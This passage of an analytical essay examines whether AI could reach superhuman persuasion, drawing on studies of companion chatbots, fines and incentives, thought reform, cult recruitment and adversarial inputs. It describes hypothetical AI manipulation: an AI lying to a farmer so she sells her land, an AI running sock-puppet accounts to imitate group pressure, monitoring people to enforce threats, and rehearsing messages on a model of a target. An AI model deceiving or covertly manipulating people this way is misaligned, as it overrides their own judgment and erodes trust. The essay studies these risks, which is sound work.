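If Marta has stopped weighing the AI's advice, she is largely deferring to its competence rather than being persuaded, though the lie means it is also manipulating her. The AI hasn't changed what she wants, either. If she finds out the next day that there was never any danger of a flood, she will want her farm back.

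The distinction matters for settled preferences because an AI that is right about frost earns credibility only on similar questions. Nobody can show Marta the correct answer to whether she should care less about her grandfather's land. The distinction matters much less to someone concerned with whether she sells the land. It is also less reassuring if many of her wants rest on beliefs, since the AI could tell her what her grandfather really thought of the farm.

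Governments have long relied on human experts with agendas of their own, such as generals who exaggerate the threats their own service would handle. Officials have coped fairly well, partly by learning each adviser's bias and partly by asking several advisers. To do the same, Marta would need an independent second opinion. If the bank, the cooperative and the hydrologist all consult the same AI as she does, they may only repeat the advice it gave her.

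She also has to find out when it was wrong. She will learn within a day whether the frost came, but if she sells the farm and the new owner builds a flood wall, she may never know whether she needed to leave. In the experiments with the 30 questions, people who didn't see the answers kept trusting an AI that had been wrong every time. Many of life's largest decisions are like this, because people seldom find out how the alternative would have turned out.

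### Companions

Many people already talk to chatbots as friends, though the sceptic says an AI lacks personal ties as well as standing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have tens of millions of active users. It notes concerns that these companions might influence people's beliefs or make them dependent, and describes the evidence on their psychological effects as mixed.

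The best evidence that an AI can create attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted one language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided in users and acted as though it cared about them. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares people whose version sought a relationship with those whose version avoided one.

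| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on it, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |

Users can form something like a tie to an AI within a month. The effects were moderate, and most people still thought of the AI as more of a tool than a friend. The most intensely friendly version put people off. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as the novelty faded. Over the month, people also felt less understood by the AI, but sadder at parting from it.

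The small effect on reliance may be the most relevant figure for persuasion. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than how the AI behaved. People who discussed personal and emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed British politics, whichever version of the AI they used. Someone who wanted to influence users might therefore do better to steer them toward personal and emotional topics than to make the chatbot charming.

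Kirk and colleagues also found that a month with a relationship-seeking AI raised people's belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. These results weakly suggest that a companion can shift beliefs gradually, but the belief was about AI itself, and the friendlier versions had simulated emotions and claimed to have experiences. Users may simply have believed those claims. We can't infer whether the same AI could have changed their views on immigration or on having children.

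Nobody seems to have tested directly whether attachment to a chatbot makes it more persuasive. The closest studies vary the chatbot's manner, and their results conflict. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people used a chatbot that coached them to be more physically active. They trusted an empathetic version more, and it tended to raise their step counts and their intention to follow its advice more, but the effects weren't strong.

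In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, the assistant was less persuasive when it was warm or when it explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. The version that did both was about as persuasive as the plain, neutral one, which was the most persuasive of the four. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who trusted the assistant more were easier to persuade, but neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion through trust. Their warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and ended with emojis, which people may reasonably have taken for salesmanship. Friends seldom do either, and they have usually known each other for longer than one conversation.

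Kalla's chatbot had eight weeks to argue quietly, long enough for some familiarity to develop, and its effect was close to zero. But it didn't try to befriend anyone, and it may rarely have had the chance to argue.

A more direct test would extend the four-week experiment by a few days. Each version of the AI would then openly make the same argument to its user, for example that they should give a tenth of their study payment to a charity. An unfamiliar AI would make that argument to another group. If attachment adds to persuasion, people with the friendlier versions should give more. Some months later, someone else would ask them to give again, which would show whether they had come to care about the charity or had only wanted to please the AI.

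## What payments, threats and control over someone's life add

A companion chatbot can ask its user for a favour, but it can't cut the user's pay or lock them in. People with money or power over others can, and they often get people to obey when no argument would have persuaded them to. The best evidence on whether they also change what people want comes from what happens after a fine ends, the payments stop or a prisoner goes home.

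### When a fine or payment backfires

Economists normally expect people to do less of something when it costs more. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers just counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

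| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The best-known explanation is motivational crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a reason people already had for acting. On this account, parents who used to hurry out of consideration for the teacher began to treat the extra time as a service they could buy, and they kept treating it that way once it was free.

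Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, in which nobody's motives change. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Once the fine appeared, they had reason to think nothing worse would happen. Lateness rose over three or four weeks instead of jumping at once, which fits the idea that parents were testing what they could get away with. On this account, the fine had a lasting effect because it changed the parents' beliefs, much as the well records changed Marta's.

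When a French city began fining late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. City officials stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff, scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude a child. Parents therefore still had a moral reason to be punctual and something worse than a fine to fear, so the result fits both explanations. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa arrangement to people recruited online, who expected to be late less often if there was a fine, but such predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour.

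Later research suggests that incentives backfire less often than the early studies implied. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that incentives for helping others often succeed. Steimanis's *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pooled experiments with 2,894 people who use land and other natural resources, and found that payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not reduce it afterwards.

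Small payments can still reduce the effort people put into good deeds. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collecting for charity raised less when paid a little than when paid nothing. A meta-analysis by Irsova found that, after correcting for journals' preference for striking results, payment had little or no effect on performance in field experiments. But it measured how well people did a task, not whether money could get them to take it on. Gneezy and Rustichini assume that a large enough fine would have made every parent pick up their children on time.

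### What some people won't sell

A bigger offer can make matters worse if a person thinks that what they are being asked to give up should not be for sale. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving up the land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. Ginges and colleagues call such a commitment a sacred value. By this measure, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees held one.

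Each person responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a deal. In one experiment, the first version asked settlers to consider a treaty under which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added American aid of $1 billion a year for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

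As an economist would expect, the money reduced anger and support for violence against the deal among people who merely had a strong preference, but it increased both among people with sacred values. A sacrifice by the other side did soften the second group. It cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers with sacred values by three-quarters, and a similar Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students.

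The billion-dollar offer was hypothetical, and people may find it easier to refuse an imaginary bribe than a real one. Earlier laboratory studies found people quite willing to compromise on values they called sacred, although those studies mostly used American students and unrealistic scenarios. In an article for the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that he and his colleagues have also seen material offers backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

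If Marta feels this way about her grandfather's land, the developer's second bid will make her angrier than his first. He might do better to apologise for how his company has treated the valley. An AI could perhaps work out which apology she wants to hear, but it couldn't make it for him. Similarly, only Israelis and Palestinians can make the concessions that softened each other's opposition, so an AI that thought of the right concession would still have to persuade their leaders to offer it.

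### Paying people to try something

An incentive can create a taste that outlasts it if it gets people to try something they had undervalued. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to either the ordinary censored internet or 18 months of free access to the uncensored one. Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students who were given it never used it, and almost none of those who did read the foreign news that China blocks.

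During the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign websites, followed by news quizzes with small cash prizes. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, these students went from almost never reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers spend about 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's site. The students kept reading after the prizes ended, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for access themselves. They also reported 21% less trust in China's government than students without access, and were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad.

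This is stronger evidence of lasting change than any of the AI experiments provide, because the new habit continued for more than a year and some people spent their own money on it. The change was still moderate, with the median student moving from the 47th percentile to the 55th across all the measures of knowledge, beliefs and plans.

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news. The prizes held their attention for a few months, and what they read changed their minds. Chen and Yang cite a similar result from Kenya, where a one-time subsidy for mosquito nets made villagers willing to pay more for a net a year later, mainly because they had learned how useful one was. In Haifa, too, the lasting effect may have come from what people learned while the incentive applied. An incentive that teaches people nothing probably has a much smaller lasting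 effect.

### Lyndon Johnson as a market maker

Instead of paying people, a persuader can look for things they already want and could get from one another. Some people who expect superhuman persuasion think most successful persuasion works this way, and compare it to market making. A market maker in shares buys from people who want to sell now, sells later to people who want to buy, and keeps a small cut. Everyone involved is better off, although the market maker has produced nothing tangible.

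Their main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s, which Robert Caro describes in his biography *Master of the Senate*. The Senate allocated committee seats largely by seniority, and many senators sat on committees that didn't suit them. As Democratic leader, Johnson treated all 203 seats as open to trade. He learned who wanted which committee, who needed campaign money, and who only needed voters to see him voting a certain way. He then arranged exchanges, and the senators who benefited knew they owed him. Many of them disliked and distrusted him but still dealt with him.

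A broker who knows everyone's wishes has an advantage because they can find exchanges that others might miss. Suppose one senator sits on Agriculture and wants Banking, a second sits on Banking and wants Commerce, and a third sits on Commerce and wants Agriculture. No swap between two of them would suit both, but a broker who knows what all three want can arrange a three-way exchange that satisfies everyone. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs, 323,400 possible three-way exchanges, and even more longer chains, which is far more than any person could check.

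An AI that knew the circumstances of millions of people could search for such deals on a scale Johnson never could. It wouldn't need to lie or change what anyone wanted. As it became known for solving people's problems, they would bring it more of them, so it would learn more and find better deals. Each customer might gain from their own deal and still wish the AI were less powerful. But anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit of their deal while hardly slowing the AI down.

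Telling two people about a trade that would suit them both is persuasion, but Johnson also offered incentives, in the form of favours of his own in return for votes. Either way, he worked with preferences that senators already had. An AI broker might get Marta to sign several contracts by finding her a tenant, a buyer for her unused water rights and a loan on better terms. But she might not accept any deal that required her to give up the farm altogether.

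One objection is that Johnson, as Senate leader, could also hand out rewards and threaten punishments. He was famous, too, for the "Johnson treatment", in which he relentlessly badgered, flattered and threatened people at very close range. If appealing to people's interests were enough, it is unclear why he needed all this.

Defenders of the market-making argument cite Caro's account of the office in reply. The leadership carried almost no formal power when Johnson took it, and his two predecessors had both lost their seats, so they think his power came from the trades he arranged. They also think the badgering carried information. Johnson had a view on every vote but couldn't reward or punish every senator each time, so a senator who got an hour of his personal attention learned that this vote really mattered to him.

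The reply is strong against the claim that Johnson's power came from his office, but weaker against the point about threats. A senator learned during that hour partly that refusing would have consequences for him, so the Johnson treatment was a credible threat as well as a signal. Johnson also started out as a senator whom the others had to deal with every week, and an AI would have to earn a comparable position.

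People on opposing sides can also compete to sway someone with offers and threats. In 2025, a newsletter writer for the prediction-market site Manifold opened a market on whether its users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Users who had bet on "yes" offered donations and made threats, and users who had bet on "no" did the same. The writer had put the chance that he would give in at 20%, but after a month he did. By then, users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and one had pleaded that he had a bet on the result with his son. The writer said he had meant to choose "no" until the last few hours, so the offers seem to have bought his decision without changing what he had wanted from the game.

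### Prisoners in Korea and China

A captor who controls someone's food, sleep, news and company has far more control over that person than Johnson had over anyone. During the Korean War, American prisoners signed peace petitions, made broadcasts for the enemy and confessed to germ warfare that had never happened. Many Americans concluded that China had found a scientific way to take over the mind, which the press called brainwashing.

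The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners returning from the Korean War and found that their captors had controlled them by ordinary means. Schein reports in *Brainwashing* that more than 40% of the prisoners had died within six months of capture, from hunger, cold and untreated illness. In the permanent camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers and held back most letters from home. Everyone had to attend daily lectures, many of them crude, including one in which the lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. Prisoners who cooperated got more food, cigarettes and freedom of movement.

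These methods produced plenty of cooperation. Between 10% and 70% of the American prisoners collaborated at least once, depending on what counts as collaboration. *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)* (Farber, Harlow and West, 1957) cites a stricter estimate, that 15% of army prisoners cooperated unduly. But Schein found virtually no ideological conversion. Only 21 Americans chose to stay behind, and Farber and colleagues doubt that all 21 were true converts.

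Farber and colleagues explain the cooperation by the three conditions in their title. Hunger and exhaustion weakened the prisoners, they depended on their captors for everything, and they lived in constant fear. Misery alone did not make anyone sign a confession, but the captors could briefly relieve it whenever a prisoner did what they wanted. A man in isolation could welcome even an interrogation as company. These conditions explain why prisoners complied, whether or not they believed what they signed.

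China put some Western missionaries, doctors and businessmen through a much more intense programme, which it called thought reform. A typical prisoner shared a cell with several Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and thought it their duty to get a sincere confession out of him. They might abuse him day and night for months. If he was in chains, he needed their help to eat. The prisoner gradually learned to see ordinary acts as crimes. For example, he might confess that he had given economic intelligence to the United States by describing a trip through farmland in a letter.

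Even this treatment rarely produced lasting converts. Schein thought perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. Of those who came out sounding like Communists, several later wondered how they could have believed such things, several wavered between the two sides, and several still believed they had been guilty. He thought genuine change required both a prisoner who was already inclined towards it and an effective group of cellmates. How long the change lasted depended partly on whether people at home supported it.

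The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a similar conclusion in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners soon after their release from prison, typically for 15 to 20 hours each, and met many of them again three or four years later. He counted one of the 25 as a true convert and had heard of only one or two more among scores of other prisoners. Most of the 25 had become harsher critics of Communism than before.

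Lifton thought the rest had changed too. They still felt fear and guilt, and still struggled with the picture of themselves that their cellmates had forced on them. Many also said they had become stronger and more sensitive to other people. But Lifton could only interview people China had let go, and most of his 15 Chinese subjects had left the country, often because they disliked thought reform. So we can't tell from his interviews how well it worked on people who stayed.

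Schein found the effects on the Chinese population difficult to judge. Almost every visitor noticed how uniformly people spoke and behaved, and he believed that the movement's idealism had a strong effect on many of the young. But when Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, there was a burst of it, so some people had evidently conformed without being convinced.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

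In the 1970s, worried parents began to hear that new religious movements were using similar techniques on their adult children. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this claim by studying the Unification Church, founded by Sun Myung Moon. Lofland and Stark had already studied the church's early American recruits. Barker obtained her own funding, interviewed members she picked at random from a complete list, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

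In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than a thousand people who attended a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join the church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984), 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

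Lifton's one convert in 25 is also 4%, although his subjects had spent one to five years in prison and Barker's had volunteered for a short stay. One convert is too few for a serious comparison, but there is no sign that chains and years of pressure made conversion much more common, perhaps because the people at Barker's workshops had already shown some interest.

Critics of the movement think Barker's figures are more alarming than they look. By one estimate, only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and they went home afterward to their families and jobs. By that comparison, getting 4% of workshop guests to give up their ordinary lives is remarkable, though it also shows that the workshops were far from irresistible.

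People's ties outside the church seem to have mattered at least as much as what they heard at the workshops. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, studied a similar 21-day series of workshops in the United States. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined accepted the church's beliefs no more than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties elsewhere. The study had only 104 people, according to Barker, so 9% is about nine recruits. The result is therefore only suggestive, though it agrees with the earlier evidence on conversion through friends.

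Some parents paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their children and lock them up until they renounced the movement. Barker reports, without giving a rate, that these converts frequently went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Statistically, most of them would have left on their own if their parents had waited.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

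The word "brainwashing" has caused much confusion in this debate. Schein said the Chinese methods were not diabolical, new or irresistible. Lifton rejected the popular image of brainwashing as a magical technique for total control, but he insisted that thought reform was a real and powerful programme and worried that disgust with the word might lead people to ignore the programme.

Sociologists still disagree about whether brainwashing is a scientific concept, as *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) describes. Most scholars of new religions reject it as circular, because people tend to accuse a group of brainwashing only when they already dislike its beliefs. Others defend a narrower version, such as the sociologist Stephen Kent, who thinks brainwashing is useful for keeping members rather than recruiting them.

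Barker's finding that 90% did not join is not evidence against Kent's version, which isn't about recruitment. The high departure rate is better evidence against it, at least for this church, since most members left on their own. A group that made leaving harder might keep more members, but some of those who stayed would only be complying.

### What an AI would need for each route

An AI would need different resources to use each of these kinds of influence.

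| Route | What usually remains afterwards | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for an act | Little, and sometimes less goodwill than before | Money for every repetition |
| Paying people to try something | A new habit, if they find it worthwhile | A small budget and something people will value |
| Arranging trades | The same wants, and more influence for the broker | Private knowledge of many people and a record of keeping promises |
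| Threats | Fear, and often hostility | The power to punish and a way of checking who obeys |
| Control of surroundings | Conversion in a few people, especially if they stay among believers | Buildings, staff and control over whom people can talk to |

The Beijing experiment suggests that an AI with limited money would get more lasting influence by paying for people's attention than for their obedience. Paying someone $100 a week to keep quiet costs $5,200 a year, and they may talk as soon as the money stops. But someone given a few small prizes to try a service may end up paying for it if they like it. An AI can't count on this if it has nothing worthwhile to offer, because people will leave when the prizes end.

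Threats require monitoring. Some of Milgram's volunteers cheated as soon as the experimenter left the room, and the Chinese camps relied heavily on informers. An AI might be unusually good at monitoring, because software can read millions of messages more cheaply than guards can. It could therefore keep people compliant for longer without changing what they wanted.

Control over someone's surroundings would be the hardest of these for an AI to get. Schein thought it was almost impossible to resist a unanimous opinion that several people seemed to have reached independently. An AI could imitate that pressure from the prison cell by running several accounts that pass as different people. But its target could still close the laptop and phone a friend, which the prisoners Lifton studied could not. To prevent that, the AI would need help from someone who already controls where people live and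 whom they can speak to, such as a government that runs prisons.

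## Could any words work on anyone?

An AI with no money, no guards and no say over where people live can still write, speak and show people things. Today's systems have changed people's views this way, but the changes are modest and mostly fade. A far more capable system might do much better, though scholars' forecasts differ on how much. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news, and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult even when AI is everywhere. These forecasts could both be right, because a highly persuasive AI may still reach few people.

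### From subhuman to total control

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean very different amounts of power. One scale divides persuasive ability into six levels.

| Level | What a speaker at this level could do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade less well than a friend or a decent salesman | Early chatbots |
| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who really wants something | AI beats expert strangers in typed argument, but nobody has tested it against friends |
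| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | A few humans, in favourable circumstances |
| Mass charismatic leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each | Religions and political movements, which tailor their message only roughly |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis, perhaps |
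| Arbitrary control | Make anyone do anything their body can do | None that involves words |

Current AI doesn't fit neatly on one level. It argues with strangers better than champion debaters do, but there is little sign that it could get a man to drive four hours to a christening, as his sister could.

The charismatic leader is the first level that clearly involves settled preferences, because people who give up a career for a cause have usually changed what they want. Arbitrary control doesn't involve preferences. Suppose some noise could make Marta's hand sign a deed of sale, the way a tap below the knee makes a leg kick. She would want her farm back as soon as the noise stopped. Because she couldn't have refused, this is closer to force than to persuasion.

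Some people think chatbots have already reached the hypnotic level with a few users, who developed delusions during long conversations and damaged their lives as a result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* replies that such cases seem fairly rare. They are also poor evidence of control, because nobody appears to have chosen the delusions in advance.

### All the great persuaders in one machine

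No human is the best at every kind of persuasion. Linch names different people as examples of peak human ability at different tasks, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for talking politics in person. One argument for a high ceiling on persuasion is that a single AI could have all their skills. This argument assumes that most people would give in to some persuader, that an AI could imitate any of these persuaders, and that it could tell which one would suit each listener.

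The first assumption matters most. Suppose an AI could imitate twenty recruiters, each of whom would win over 4% of the people who heard them out, as the Unification Church's London workshops did. If susceptibility to one recruiter had nothing to do with susceptibility to the others, the share of people whom at least one recruiter could win over would be

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%.

If the same people were susceptible to all twenty, the share would still be 4%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and the evidence on conversion suggests a lot of overlap. People with weak ties outside a group seem more open to joining it, which would presumably help any recruiter.

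Believers in a high ceiling also point to Adolf Hitler, who joined a party with about 55 members in 1919 and ruled Germany 14 years later. There is no obvious reason why the most persuasive person so far should mark the limit of what is possible.

Sceptics reply that the success of such leaders depends heavily on circumstances. Hitler was already an experienced speaker in 1928, when his party won under 3% of the vote. Four years later, in the middle of a depression, it won 37%. Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal couple rested largely on their belief that he could heal their son's haemophilia, and noblemen who didn't share that belief murdered him. It is also hard to find anyone who repeatedly rose to power in quite different political systems, though one might expect such people to exist if the skill worked in any setting.

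An AI could wait for the right circumstances, or support many ambitious people and concentrate on those who were succeeding. It might gain a powerful ally this way, but it still could not pick an arbitrary person and convert them.

### Rehearsing on a model of the listener

An AI persuader could build a model of its listener from their messages and try thousands of approaches on the model before saying anything, much as a chess program tries many lines of play before it moves. The chatbot in the 19-model study that chose among a dozen or more drafts did a simple version of this.

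The value of more rehearsal depends on how good the model is. Suppose the effects of different messages on Marta follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. An AI that drafts N messages and sends the one its model ranks highest can expect to beat its average message by

gain = r × 3 × e(N).

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and e(N) is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of N random draws typically lies.

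| Messages tried on the model | Gain if predictions are perfect (r = 1) | Gain if they are rough (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 14.6 points | 4.4 points |

Rehearsing a million messages instead of ten roughly triples the gain, and so does predicting Marta's reactions perfectly instead of crudely.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program on a model of human behaviour before using it on people. Players repeatedly chose between two squares. Before each choice, the program secretly decided whether each square would give a reward. It was designed to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game.

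The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 earlier players, and the program practised against this network. It then played 157 new people, who chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% you might expect from equal rewards. The program tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

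The program steered people with rewards instead of words, and people don't care much which square they click on. It also did worse with real people than with the network it had practised on, which chose the target 76% of the time. About a quarter of its advantage disappeared, though part of the loss may have come from differences between the old and new players. A longer search could widen the gap, because it would find more of the network's mistakes as well as more of the person's weaknesses.

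The table is also based on the assumption that messages' effects follow a bell curve, so messages with extreme effects are very rare. If one sentence in a billion had a huge effect on Marta, searching would be much more effective than the table shows.

### Inputs that trip up a brain

A researcher can make an artificial neural network classify a photograph of a bear as a truck by changing the pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A brain is also a neural network, so perhaps some innocent-looking string of words could set off a particular action in a person.

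Human perception does have weaknesses of this kind, but the known ones are mild. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that images altered to fool networks also pushed people towards the intended wrong answer when shown only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People picked the version that networks found more cat-like only a few percentage points more often than chance, and neither answer contradicted what the photograph plainly showed.

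Speech can mislead people more noticeably, as in the McGurk effect, where seeing a speaker's lips changes which sound a listener hears. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, estimated that a significant share of ordinary words and sentences can produce this illusion. They also made new recordings like the well-known clip that some people hear as "Yanny" and others as "Laurel". But mishearing a word is very different from acquiring a new preference.

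Tuckute, Sathe and Srikant (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a language model to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the intended effect on people the model had no data about. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. A strange sentence may raise activity in these areas without making anyone believe it.

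Researchers have done something similar with pictures. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images that reliably activated chosen parts of the visual system. *MindPilot* (2026) adjusted images to bring a person's brain waves closer to a target pattern and, in a separate experiment, to change how pleasant people rated the images. It also found that quite different images can produce similar brain waves, so an AI could produce the target pattern without knowing what the person was thinking.

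Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so an image can sometimes drastically change what happens in the brain. However, a seizure is a breakdown of coordinated activity, whereas reading and signing a deed requires a lot of coordination.

Finding a harmful input would be difficult even if one existed. An attacker with a copy of an artificial network can test millions of inputs on it without changing it, but Marta remembers the first odd message and may not read the second. An AI could instead test messages on a model of her brain, since inputs that fool one artificial network often fool others. But the images in these studies were made to fool artificial networks, and they influenced people only slightly.

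Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any system, human or machine, that sometimes makes mistakes with ordinary inputs will also have adversarial inputs. If so, Marta probably has some. It doesn't follow that they are the same as a machine's, that they would affect what she wants, or that anyone could find them.

### How much fits through a conversation

In some activities, even perfect play is barely better than what humans can do. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child. Persuasion might be closer to noughts and crosses than to chess, especially as humans have practised it for far longer than skills like algebra. AI's lead over champion debaters shows that the best humans had not reached the limit in short typed arguments, but it doesn't show how much further AI could improve.

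Words carry little information, but that alone doesn't rule out their controlling a brain. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so ten words carry about 60 bits, which is enough to pick one message out of a billion billion. A short message, such as "your house is on fire," can also have a large effect if the listener already has a reason to respond to it.

How much the AI can learn about the listener is probably the tighter limit. Two computers can show the same picture while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Similarly, two people may give the same answers for different reasons, and an AI that sees only their answers can't tell which argument would persuade each of them. It could learn much more from ten years of a person's private messages, or from video of their face. Images and speech would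 also give it more ways to influence the person than text alone.

Brains may also be too complicated or chaotic to simulate. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and predictions about a person might fail in the same way. If an AI could predict the gist of Marta's next reply 80% of the time, and each prediction depended on the one before, it would correctly predict a ten-reply conversation only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

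This is a serious objection to arbitrary control, which requires exact predictions, but a much weaker one to ordinary persuasion. An AI can change its plan after each reply, just as a driver corrects for gusts of wind without forecasting them. Marta's friends also know which subjects make her angry without simulating her brain.

### Practice with slow feedback

A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. A persuader trying to change settled preferences would have to wait months to learn what people still wanted. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unworkable to train a program directly on humans even to influence which square they chose, because people respond slowly and the program needed many examples.

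Suppose that over ten months, one version of a chatbot shifts people half a point more on average than another does, and individual changes have a standard deviation of about 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 25,000 people for each version. That is far too many for most academic studies, but a company with 100 million users could run 2,000 such comparisons at once.

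The company would still have to find out what its users wanted. Some users tell a chatbot that it has convinced them, which gives the company free training data, though a few are probably saying so to end the conversation politely. Purchases are harder to fake, and repeatedly renewed subscriptions are some evidence of lasting wants. But a system learns to produce whatever its makers reward, so a chatbot trained to sell things might not become much better at changing what people value. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

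Developers could also let an AI practise on other AIs, which respond at once and can continue indefinitely, though it might learn mainly what persuades AIs. Even so, the lack of good data is more likely to delay very strong persuasion than to prevent it, particularly if greater general intelligence also improves social skill.

### Wary listeners

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He gave an evolutionary reason in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who were mostly harmed by listening would evolve to stop. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs appear. Only a fit gazelle can do this well, so the dogs avoid a hopeless chase by paying attention.

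Chimpanzees generally ignore someone who points at something to help them. Mercier thinks humans can safely accept far more from one another because they are better at checking what they are told, by asking whether a claim fits what they know, whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker wants. He calls this "open vigilance".

The evolutionary argument still leaves room for some successful deception. If a listener gains 10 units from each honest message and loses 50 from each lie, listening benefits them overall as long as fewer than one message in six is a lie. A species could therefore go on believing a speaker who lied one time in ten.

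People also evolved among neighbours, without mass media or chatbots, so AI might exploit their trust the way junk food exploits tastes that once helped them choose a good diet. Mercier replied to 80,000 Hours that even overweight people typically eat only about 10% more than they should, despite plentiful cheap food. He thinks people today make bigger mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

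Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are wary but argues that Mercier underestimates how well deceivers get around this wariness. In his book, Mercier recalls that as a student he gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet, and explains that it is awkward to tell a respectable-looking man that you think he is a fraud. The review takes this as evidence that a deceiver can exploit politeness and respect for status. It also argues that wariness may only have led deceivers to develop more elaborate tricks.

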